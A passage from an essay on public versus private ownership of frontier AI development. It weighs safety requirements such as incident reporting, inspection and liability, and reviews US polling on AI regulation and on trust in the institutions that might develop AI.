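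A law that reserved AI for public bodies could make them safer by requiring them to report serious incidents publicly, admit independent inspectors and face the same lawsuits and penalties as a company. The same requirements would make private laboratories safer. To show that ownership itself made a difference, researchers would need to compare public, private and worker-owned laboratories that faced equal inspection, liability and competition. No country has all three kinds developing frontier AI.

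### What the public wants

Pollsters have asked Americans much more about regulating AI than about who should own it. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. That is strong support for regulation, but people who want these rules could still want private companies to develop AI.

Surveys about trust offer mixed support for public ownership. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. In another Pew survey that year, only 17% trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. In 2018 Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans whom they trusted to develop AI in the public interest. University researchers and the US military ranked highest, each trusted by about half of respondents. The federal government ranked below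 most technology companies, though Facebook came last.

People may prefer a public laboratory at a university to one run by a government department, although both could qualify as public bodies. Their answers to a poll could also depend on which details it includes. Respondents told only about a $1,000 annual payment would be judging a different proposal from those told the cost of buying the companies, or asked whether the president should appoint the people in charge.
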